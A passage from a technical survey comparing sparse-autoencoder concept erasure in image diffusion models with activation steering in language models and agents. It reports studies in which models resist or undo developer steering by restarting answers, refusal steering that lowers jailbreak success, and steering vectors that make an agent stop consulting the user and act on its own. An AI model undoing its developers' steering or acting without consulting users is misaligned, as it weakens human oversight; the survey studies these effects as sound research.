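where *S*_T is a diagonal matrix with ones for text tokens and zeros for image tokens. The learned change Δ*W* thus applies only to text. If a text token and an image token both have the value 2, *W* is 1 and Δ*W* is −0.5, the text token becomes 1 and the image token stays at 2. With this restriction, earlier erasure methods no longer destroyed the pictures, though some erased too little or left visible flaws. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a rule that limits the erasure when it starts to harm other concepts.

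In an ordinary language model, the request and the model's work are both text tokens. The harness could still label tokens by source and restrict an edit to those supplied by the user or a tool. That would protect the model's writing, but the edit would miss the concept once the model had written it down. Erasure can still work with shared weights, since ELM changes them in language models without such a collapse, helped by its preservation term.

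### Partial counterparts in agents

The closest match to a text-to-image model's text encoder may be the image input of a model that takes pictures and generates text. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, uses a vision encoder and a small projector to turn a picture into tokens, which it places in the same sequence as the words. All information that comes directly from the picture passes through the projector, so a developer could filter it there once, before the language model processes it.

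Text and image inputs may share features. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on LLaVA's middle layers and compared the features active when the model defined a word, such as "clock", with those active when it described a picture of the same thing. The strongest features overlapped for nearly every class they examined. They present this as a qualitative observation, and some of the overlap may come from the words the model was writing, because they took the features from its response to the picture. If the overlap holds up, an edit to the middle layers might suppress a concept whether it appeared as a word or as a picture, though the edit would still have to run on every token.

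A system prompt, the developer's opening instructions, resembles the conditioning embedding in another way, since its activations stay fixed as the conversation grows. A developer could edit those activations once and keep the result in memory. But the system prompt is only one of many influences on the output, and it is an unlikely source of unwanted concepts because the developer writes it. Editing its activations would be more useful for strengthening an instruction than for erasing a concept.

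Text that an agent retrieves from a web page or a file is a more likely source of harmful content, and the harness can identify exactly where that text begins and ends. It could run an SAE on those positions before the agent acts on them. Blocking a concept there wouldn't stop it from arriving through another tool, a later message or the model's own knowledge. The harness can also delete or rewrite retrieved text, so an SAE would be worth using only if it recognized harmful content that a text filter would miss. A fair test would give the SAE and the filter the same retrieved pages, including paraphrased and misspelled versions, and measure how often the agent still acted on the unwanted content and how often it lost information it needed.

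## Detecting a concept compared with controlling it

Researchers detect a feature with an SAE's encoder and change it with a direction from the decoder. The encoder and decoder are trained together to reproduce ordinary activations, and this training doesn't test how changing a feature affects the picture or text. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at controlling it.

### Scoring features and reversing them

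In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the denoising network instead of the text encoder. They trained one SAE for objects and one for styles, each on activations from a single cross-attention block across all 50 denoising steps. They tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles, which comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on those pictures.

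To find the features for a concept *c*, they compare each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with and without it:

$$\text{score}(i, t, c) = \frac{\mu(i, t, D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j, t, D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i, t, D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j, t, D_{\neg c})}$$

Here μ is the average activation of feature *i* at denoising step *t*, *D*_c is the set of examples with the concept, and *D*_¬c is the set without it. Suppose the averages of all features add up to 10 in each set. A feature that averages 0.5 in pictures of horses and 0.05 in other pictures scores 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045. A feature for outlines that averages 1 in both sets scores zero, although it is more active.

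Most features score close to zero, and SAeUron edits only those above a threshold. Wherever such a feature *f*ᵢ is more active than its overall average, the method replaces its activation with

$$f_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu(i, t, D_c)\,f_i, \qquad \gamma_c < 0$$

If the horse feature has an activation of 4 at some patch, the average is 0.5 and γ is −10, the new value is −10 × 0.5 × 4 = −20. Switching the feature off would move the model's activation 4 units along the feature's direction, but this edit moves it 24. Cywiński and Deja call the average a normalization, but the formula multiplies by it, so doubling every activation would make the new value four times as large. An SAE of this type never produces negative activations, so nothing in its training determines what −20 units of "horse" should look like.

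A concept may be spread over several features, which makes the right set hard to find. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, therefore used labels from the prompts to tie each concept to one feature. After ordinary training, they assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature and train further with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

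*T* is the set of concepts in the picture, *v* is the encoder's score for the assigned feature before TopK, and σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 for a score of 0 but only 0.05 for a score of 3, so training pushes the horse feature to respond strongly to horses. Other loss terms keep activations sparse and discourage object features from rising and falling together with style features.

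SAEmnesia erases an object by reversing that one feature. On UnlearnCanvas, it averaged 91.51% across three accuracies, compared with 82.29% for SAeUron. These accuracies measure how often a classifier no longer finds the erased object, still finds other objects, and still recognizes the style. Needing only one feature per concept also cut the search for good settings by 96.67%.

### Replacing patches instead of steering

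None of these accuracies measures whether the picture looks right. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues steered with four SAEs and examined the resulting activations and pictures. The four were SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a supervised design that other researchers had developed for language models), and the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo. Steering with G-SAE or the SDXL Turbo SAE shifts the original activation by a fixed amount along the concept's direction wherever the SAE detects the concept.

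At the median strength, between 19% and 84% of the individual numbers in the activations fell outside the range seen in the unedited model. Typical activation vectors had a length of about 100 before the edit, and some reached 1,000 after it. Cassano and colleagues then used a vision-language model to check the pictures for blank regions, blobs that clashed with their surroundings and ghostly silhouettes. It found such artifacts in 1–2% of pictures from the unedited model and in about half of the steered ones.

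Their repair, Patch Embedding Replacement, uses the SAE only to find the object. A patch counts as part of the object if any of the concept's features exceeds its average there, and the method usually marks the adjacent patches too. It then overwrites every marked patch *p* with the activation of a randomly chosen unmarked patch *q* from the same picture and the same pass through the network:

$$\tilde{x}_p = x_q, \qquad q \sim \text{Uniform}(\text{unmarked patches})$$

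On a 16 × 16 grid, a horse might cover 40 of the 256 patches, or 65 with its margin. Each of those 65 would receive a vector from the sky, the grass or the fence. There is no strength setting to tune, and the network has just produced every vector used.

| SAE | Numbers outside the normal range when steered | Artifacts: steering | Artifacts: replacement | Average accuracy: steering | Average accuracy: replacement |
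|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.29% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.51% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.94% | 95.33% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 49.74% | 50.24% |

The 95.33% score is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, the best earlier SAE method for objects, and about one point above SalUn, a fine-tuning method that scored 94.28%. If the average also counts pictures without artifacts, SAEmnesia with replacement scores slightly higher than G-SAE with replacement, at 91.44% compared with 90.88%.

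People saw a larger improvement than the automated judge did. On 150 pictures, a majority of 18 raters found artifacts in none of the unedited pictures, 90.7% of those steered with SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those with replaced patches. The automated judge had found artifacts in only 39.5% of steered pictures. In a separate comparison, raters chose replacement over SAEmnesia's steering in 885 of the 927 judgments where they had a preference, and called both pictures bad in another 231.

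Replacement reduced artifacts much more for some objects than for others. With SAeUron, it cut the artifact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4%. Replacement also didn't make erasure more robust. After an attack with UnlearnDiffAtk, SAeUron kept the object out of 34.2% of pictures with steering and 28.3% with replacement.

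On SDXL Turbo, replacement nearly eliminated the artifacts but removed the object from only 14.41% of pictures, compared with 13.92% under steering. Keeping activations normal evidently makes the picture cleaner but doesn't reliably remove the object. The network may redraw the object from the prompt in later blocks, or the SAE may have missed too much of it. With SAeUron, marking only the detected patches removed the object in 49.12% of cases, and adding a margin of one patch raised this to 85.37%, so traces of the object extended beyond the patches where its features were active.

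### Training a block to reproduce the edit

*Concept Acupuncturist* reports that SAE features can guide precise erasure if they are used to create training targets instead of being applied during generation. It scores features as SAeUron does, searches four blocks for the highest-scoring feature, and edits that block's output. It multiplies the highest-scoring feature by a negative number *a*, and lower-scoring features by a fraction of *a* proportional to their scores. With *a* = −8, a feature with half the top score is multiplied by −4, and one with less than a fifth of the top score is left unchanged.

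The method then fine-tunes only that block to produce the edited output for prompts with the concept and its original output for other prompts. After fine-tuning, the SAE is no longer needed. By contrast, running SAeUron added 73% to SDXL Turbo's generation time. The table gives averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The FID here appears to measure distance from the unedited model's pictures.

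| Model | SAeUron: concept absent | FID | Concept Acupuncturist: concept absent | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, one step | 43.68% | 27.85 | 80.02% | 29.84 |
| SDXL Turbo, four steps | 22.86% | 27.79 | 69.12% | 30.52 |
| SDXL | 42.10% | 47.38 | 89.20% | 43.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.40% | 266.78 | 95.40% | 82.29 |

The last row is the best evidence for the method. Both approaches erased nearly everything, but steering changed the pictures far more. This is surprising because the trained block's targets come from the same kind of negative multiplication. The block may do less damage because it also has to reproduce its ordinary output on other prompts, which keeps it from matching the most extreme targets exactly.

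The claim of precision is harder to accept. Parachutes disappeared from only 45.60% of pictures generated in one step, and erasing nudity sometimes removed the whole person. *Concept Acupuncturist* reports higher precision than three other methods on two new measures, but both track SAE features, and the paper acknowledges that this may favour methods built on SAEs. It doesn't measure how many activations leave their normal range. Its results show that SAE features can be useful for training, but they could still be poor controls during generation.

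### The same gap in language models

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on two Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered unrelated instructions while a method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then rated the concept's presence, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

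$$S = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three gives zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
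| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The linear probe, a simple classifier whose direction doubles as a steering vector, detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE, so the gap between detection and steering is not limited to SAEs. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which also uses one direction per concept for both tasks, but they train it both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It did well at both, although prompting still steered better.

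AxBench measures adding a concept, while most of the image work measures removing one. It also covers only short answers, up to 128 tokens.

A feature can control the intended behaviour and still harm the model in other ways. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a search by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues for features that make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests. They recorded which features were active while the model declined to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, raised each candidate in turn, and kept the one that increased refusals most. They then fixed its activation at 10 or 12 on every token. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

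| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Refusal feature at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Refusal feature at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The feature clearly affects refusal, and at 12 it also lowered the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several turns from 55.92% to 32.58%. But the model became much worse at mathematics and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers, so excessive caution doesn't explain the drop. They saw similar damage when they raised a feature for philosophy, and the model then claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also reduced accuracy.

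In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the published labels were poor. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching each feature's activity to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They discarded rare tags and features with little direct influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each.

On several of the sites' subjects, steering then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of weights. This is a large improvement, since LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting still worked better, and its results also improved, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier to work with than many automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

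Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the improvement partly to AxBench's use of a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Better labels and stricter selection are more likely causes. Steering can also score well when it produces behaviour that few users would want. With an "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking, and received 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage.

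### Testing for a shared cause

Poor feature choice accounts for part of the problem in both fields. In images, tying each object to one feature raised accuracy by more than nine points, but the artifact rate fell only from 57.0% to 49.8%. In language models, differences in selection explain the disagreement between AxBench and the reply. AxBench started from a list of concepts and required steering every one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of feature and label that matched best. Some features are therefore good controls, but a developer who needs to suppress a particular concept may not find one for it.

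Choosing which features to change is harder when concepts share them. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that when SAeUron erases dogs in a cartoon style, it also spoils flowers in a cartoon style. They add a training term that makes the SAE's activations similar for pictures with the same combination of object and style and dissimilar for pictures with different combinations, and they report less interference. They treat patch replacement as a solution to a separate problem. This fits the evidence, because a feature could belong to only one concept and still produce abnormal activations when multiplied by −10.

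Reconstruction error is the easiest candidate to rule out as a general cause. AxBench adds a vector to the original activation, so nothing passes through the decoder's imperfect reconstruction. O'Brien and colleagues put the error back after editing. The formula for SAeUron in *Look But Don't Touch* leaves the error out, although Cywiński and Deja say they keep it, so error may have inflated the damage measured for that method. But the G-SAE and SDXL Turbo edits also shift the original activation directly, and both produced artifacts in more than 40% of pictures. (*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) avoids the error in a text encoder by applying only the decoded difference.)

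Activations outside the normal range explain much of the visual damage, because artifacts fell sharply for all four SAEs when the replacement vectors came from the network itself. But a higher share of abnormal vectors doesn't always produce more artifacts. G-SAE produced fewer than SAEmnesia, even though 99.5% of its steered vectors had abnormal lengths, compared with 44.7% for SAEmnesia. Larger interventions also do more damage in language models. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant, and in Phi-3 Mini, raising the refusal feature from 10 to 12 halved the mathematics score.

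Size can't be the whole explanation there either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared edits that distorted the activations of a small Qwen model equally. They chose three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced placeholders in 7 of 72 such texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that caused the same distortion. The three features apparently also help the model write about ordinary things. Something similar might explain why a philosophy feature damaged Phi-3 Mini's general knowledge.

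The remaining possible explanation is that a feature marks a context without causing the behaviour people associate with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a feature that was most active on statements such as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, the Qwen model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature moderately replaced some disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice, and strengthening it further reduced the rate to zero, although a developer who trusted the feature's label would have expected more disclaimers.

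Even if a direction detects a concept perfectly, adding it to an activation can change other concepts too. Suppose an activation has two numbers, Van Gogh's style adds to the first, and dusk adds equally to both. A picture with 1 unit of style and 2 of dusk then has the activation (3, 2). The best detector of style subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction gives (4, 1), which corresponds to 3 units of style and 1 of dusk, so the edit adds too much style and removes some dusk. The direction of the style itself is (1, 0), and adding it gives (4, 2), which is one more unit of style and the same amount of dusk.

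A linear probe learns the detector's direction. The difference in means recovers the style's direction if dusk is equally common in both sets of examples. This may be why it steered better than the probe in AxBench while detecting equally well. Steering with an SAE's decoder avoids the error of using the detector's direction, but choosing SAE features by how they respond still doesn't guarantee their effects.

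The failures in both fields therefore seem to share a general cause, which is that methods are trained or selected for recognition without being tested for their effects, but the mix of failures differs. In image models, the features usually influence the right object, and the main problem is the size of the edit. In language models, many features have little of the labelled effect, and some that work also disturb unrelated abilities. SAE-Audit restored cats with a few features, which shows that SAE directions can have strong, specific effects. Researchers could separate the causes by steering one language model with features chosen for detection and others chosen for effect, and by rescaling each edited activation to its original length. If rescaling restored general ability but not the intended behaviour, the size of the edit would explain the lost ability, and choosing features for detection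 would explain the missing behaviour.

### What patch replacement would mean for text

Replacement works on objects because most pictures contain patches without the object, and a patch of grass can acceptably replace a patch of horse. Text has no such ready substitutes. Suppose a language model has written "The harbour at dusk, painted by Van Gogh" and a developer overwrites the activation at "Gogh" with the one at "dusk". In the upper layers, each activation mainly helps predict the next token, so the model may now continue with a comma, as it did after "dusk". In lower layers, the swap would put a time of day where the sentence needs a painter. The replacement can only come from an earlier token, and the model can't revise the resulting word in a later step.

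Some concepts also leave no neutral tokens. In a long answer about growing a dangerous virus, nearly every sentence may depend on the subject. Styles pose the same difficulty in images, since Van Gogh's brushwork covers both the sky and the water. Cassano and colleagues tested replacement on objects and nudity, but dangerous knowledge is probably more like a style than an object.

The choice of donor may matter less than it seems. In the image experiments, filling marked patches with random noise gave an average accuracy of 89.86%, compared with 90.95% for random patches from the same picture. However, using the nearest unmarked patch removed the object in only 59.51% of cases, compared with 77.84% for a random one, presumably because nearby patches still carry traces of the object. The result for noise may not carry over to ordinary language models, because they aren't built to turn noise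 into something sensible, as a denoising network is.

A better source of replacement activations for text would be the same position in a parallel run. The developer could run the model on "painted by a local artist" and copy activations from there, much as researchers swap activations between paired prompts to locate a concept. The copied vectors would come from ordinary processing and fit the grammar. But the developer would have to write or generate a counterpart for each passage, align the tokens, and run the model a second time. The two texts would also have to stay matched as the answer grew, or the copied activations would soon correspond to a different sentence.

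It may be simpler to keep detection separate from action but not swap activations. When a detector responds, the software could discard the last sentence and have the model write it again with an added instruction, so that all activations come from ordinary processing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related approach, steering only when a classifier flags the prompt, which would spare harmless requests the damage that steering causes. AxBench gives some reason to prefer an instruction to steering, since prompting scored highest. It also suggests using difference in means instead of an SAE as the detector when the concept is known in advance, because difference in means needed only 144 labelled examples per concept and detected concepts at least as well.

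## Interventions over many tokens and many turns

Most results so far concern a single picture or short answer, but an agent may write thousands of tokens and read many tool results. How long an intervention's effect lasts depends partly on when we intervene and on whether the model can still revise what it has produced, as a diffusion model can.

### What is still open at each denoising step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi used SAEs to find which parts of a picture can still change at different points in denoising. They trained separate SAEs on activations from the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labelled each feature with the objects that appear where it is active. From these labels they predicted where each object in the prompt would appear in the picture.

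They scored a prediction by dividing the area it shares with the object's true region by the total area the two cover. If each covers 10 patches and they share 4, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. Activations from the first step already gave an average score of 0.26, although the model's output then showed nothing recognizable. By the middle of denoising, the layout was almost as predictable as at the end.

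The effects of interventions followed the same stages. During the first 40% of denoising, strengthening a "book" feature in one corner and weakening it elsewhere put the book in that corner. During the next 40%, the same edit no longer moved the book, and in one picture it turned a teacup in the chosen corner into a second book. Adding a "cartoon" feature everywhere early in denoising rearranged the picture without making it a cartoon. In the middle, this edit changed the style and kept the layout, and in the last 20% it altered only texture. The evidence is example pictures for three objects and three styles, without success rates, so the boundaries between stages are rough.

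### The same question in text that denoises

Language models that generate text by denoising can show whether this timetable is specific to images or results from denoising. *Steering Without Breaking* trained SAEs on four such models: MDLM (124 million parameters), SEDD (124 million), DREAM (7 billion) and LLaDA (8 billion). It picked features that separate, for example, sports news from business news, and recorded when those features grew during generation.

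On MDLM, the features for topic completed half their growth in the first 2% of the steps, while those for sentiment took 23%. This order resembles the way image models settle layout before style. But on DREAM, topic, sentiment and style all emerged in the final quarter of the steps, probably because its developers started from an autoregressive model. Text can therefore settle in stages as images do, but denoising alone doesn't determine when each feature emerges. These models are also less free to revise than an image generator, since they usually keep a word once they have filled it in.

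The study used these timetables to decide when to steer. It divided generation into blocks, measured the share *f* of an attribute's growth in each block *b*, and set the steering strength in proportion to

$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

If four blocks account for 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the growth, their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, whereas uniform steering would give every block a weight of 1.

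A simplified calculation shows why this should help. Suppose steering with strength α at a step gains α*s*, where *s* is the attribute's sensitivity at that step, and does damage of ½α². If four steps have sensitivities of 3, 1, 0 and 0, steering with strength 1 at every step gains 4 in total and does damage of 2. Making strength proportional to sensitivity gains 6.3 for the same damage, or gains 4 with only 40% of the damage. Nobody can observe the sensitivities directly, so the growth of the features serves as a proxy.

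The table gives averages over topic, sentiment and style. The control score is a classifier's confidence that the text has the target attribute, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Unsteered fluency | Uniform: control | Uniform: fluency | Adaptive: control | Adaptive: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 2.32 | 89.5% | 2.06 | 89.1% | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 2.23 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 89.1% | 2.17 |
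| LLaDA | 3.56 | 95.0% | 2.56 | 84.8% | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 3.75 | 99.5% | 2.05 | 98.8% | 2.21 |

On SEDD and LLaDA, part of the better fluency came from weaker control. When the study compared the two schedules at equal control, the adaptive one gave better quality 82.2% of the time. It also disturbed other attributes less: on MDLM, by up to 33 percentage points, compared with up to 57 under the other schedule. Both schedules badly damaged DREAM's output, and a simple difference between class averages worked better on that model, with 95.5% control and a fluency of 2.96.

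### Reading back what steering wrote

An ordinary language model computes each token in one pass through its layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested how long a steering vector matters within that pass by adding it at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all fourteen cases with a clear steering effect, the subtraction cancelled the effect unless it came late in the network, from about the 18th to the 25th block. Before that point, the layers between the addition and the subtraction had not turned the vector into a lasting change.

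Text written under steering remains in the context after the steering stops. It can prolong the steering's effect or lead the model to correct itself.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such corrections in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave models 38 requests for explanations and strengthened an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the second still brought in a law of optics.

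Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the restart improved the answer. The four smaller models improved in under 1% of theirs. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The effect also depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 points. Much weaker steering rarely disrupted the answer, and much stronger steering led to repetition. When they used one strength for all features, the rate peaked at 1.0%. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed subtler recoveries, and they could not tell whether the largest model differed because of its size, architecture or training.

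The model might restart because it detects the interference or because it reads its own off-topic text. To distinguish these, the researchers gave an unsteered copy the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the derailed answers. The copy restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 2–3% and about 50% under steering. The text alone is evidently enough to prompt a restart, and steering hinders recovery.

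The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. For 447 episodes of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7 for relevance, text that continued an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own corrected text scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its restart scored 54.5. The presence of earlier on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process. Some of it may also be due to selection, because the model had recovered in all 447 episodes, while the other continuations were new attempts that could fail.

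There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to these restarts. Switching off 26 features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features didn't lower it. Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself wandering had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 14.8%. An agent with instructions to check its own work might therefore undo more of a developer's steering than a chatbot would. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, so it is unknown whether models also resist steering that makes them more honest or cautious.

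### Steering fewer tokens

If written text carries part of the effect forward, a developer may not need to steer every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability *p*. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. Making the text fearful or sad required steering more tokens, and steering 70% of them achieved over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

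They also tried steering only a block of the first 32 or 64 tokens. For fear, steering a random half of all tokens had about twice the effect of the block method. This may not show that early steering fades, because at that setting the block method left half of the answers unsteered, which would by itself halve its average effect.

A second study asks which tokens to choose. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measure at each token how far the activation already points in the wanted direction, ŝ, and compare it with a target *s*\*. One method steers the tokens that fall furthest short. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of the shortfall:

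$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = \text{clip}(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t;\, 0, 1)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of steering token *t*, β sets how quickly older tokens lose weight in the running average, and *p*₀ and the two κ values are settings. With β = 0.1, *p*₀ = 0.3, κ_p = 0.2 and κ_i = 0.4, if a token falls short by 1 after text that was on target, the running average is 0.1 and the probability is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.54. If the text has been falling short by 1 for a long time, the running average is 1 and the probability is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9. CLABS is therefore more likely to steer during a lasting drift than after one stray token.

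When only a small share of tokens could be steered, both methods of choosing them changed the output two to three times as much as choosing at random. The table shows how much worse Gemma-2-2B did on ordinary instructions when steered with a vector against toxicity.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 1% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 4% |
| The half furthest from the target | 24.5 | 2% |
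| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 1% |
| All | 41.2 | 9% |

Most of the gain comes from using the current token, and the memory adds a little. The approach resembles the adaptive schedule for text diffusion, but a diffusion model goes through the same numbered steps every time, so researchers can use measurements to set the schedule in advance. A language model's text develops differently in each answer, so the software has to set the schedule during generation.

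### Twenty turns of conversation

Over a longer conversation, steering can fail because its effect wears off or because it degrades the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the second failure in Qwen3-8B, which was steered towards concepts from AxBench for 20 turns. With the standard method of adding a vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%. That drop came from a loss of fluency, since the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%.

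The damage from steering depends on which behaviour it targets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B against dismissiveness at constant strength raised repetition within a reply from about 4% to 18% by turn nine. Repetition stayed below 5% when the target was dishonesty.

Developers can cap the steering strength at each token. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which uses steering vectors to give agents a memory for procedures, picks the largest strength that keeps the next-token probabilities within a set KL divergence of the unsteered ones. Such a cap limits the damage at each token but not over a whole text, because the divergences add up. A limit of 0.01 per token allows a total of 10 over 1,000 tokens.

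*DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter to steer a model, using only single answers, and the steering weakens over a conversation. Requests at turns 2 to 10 scored 0.65 lower than the same requests asked alone. When half the training requests were preceded by unrelated turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original adapter. At least some of the weakening therefore came from training on short contexts rather than from a limit of steering itself.

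*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) tested occupational roles over 30 turns and found that steering was no more persistent than prompting, even though software can reapply a steering vector at every token while an instruction falls further back in the conversation. The comparison used only 18 conversations, so it could have missed a modest advantage for steering.

### Whether an agent asks or acts

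*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tests steering on a language agent that carries out complete tasks. The agent runs on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Yap gave it 50 tasks in coding, research, communication and data analysis, and tools for running code, searching the web, reading and writing files, and asking the user questions. Yap prepared the tools' replies in advance and allowed at most five turns per task. Yap ran the tasks under one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, for a total of 1,800 runs.

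Yap built vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. The autonomy vector worked best. At a strength of 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10, an increase of about one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). At a strength of 5, the model made no tool calls in any task.

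The other vectors mostly failed to change the trait they were named after. The table gives their effects in Cohen's *d* at a strength of 2.

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

The vectors for persistence and deference lowered the traits they were meant to raise. Yap concludes that all five vectors shift a single underlying tendency to act independently or defer to the user. They share this effect on behaviour even though they point in nearly unrelated directions in activation space.

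The measure of autonomy weakens this conclusion. It counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so an agent that does nothing also qualifies. Under the risk vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. Some of the apparent common tendency is probably inactivity. The autonomy vector is a better case because it increased actions and reduced questions. Yap didn't compare these vectors with a simple difference in means or measure whether the tasks turned out well.

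Steering only while the model processed its prompt still increased tool calls (*d* = 0.61), but steering only while it generated tokens had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.02). Yap infers that the model settles whether to ask or act as it processes the prompt. However, with 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and this model's mix of recurrent and attention layers may carry decisions forward in an unusual way. Steering during generation does affect toxicity, so the right time to steer may depend on whether the target is a decision or a style of writing. An agent also processes each tool result before its next decision, so a developer might have to steer then too.

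### Steering the choice of a tool

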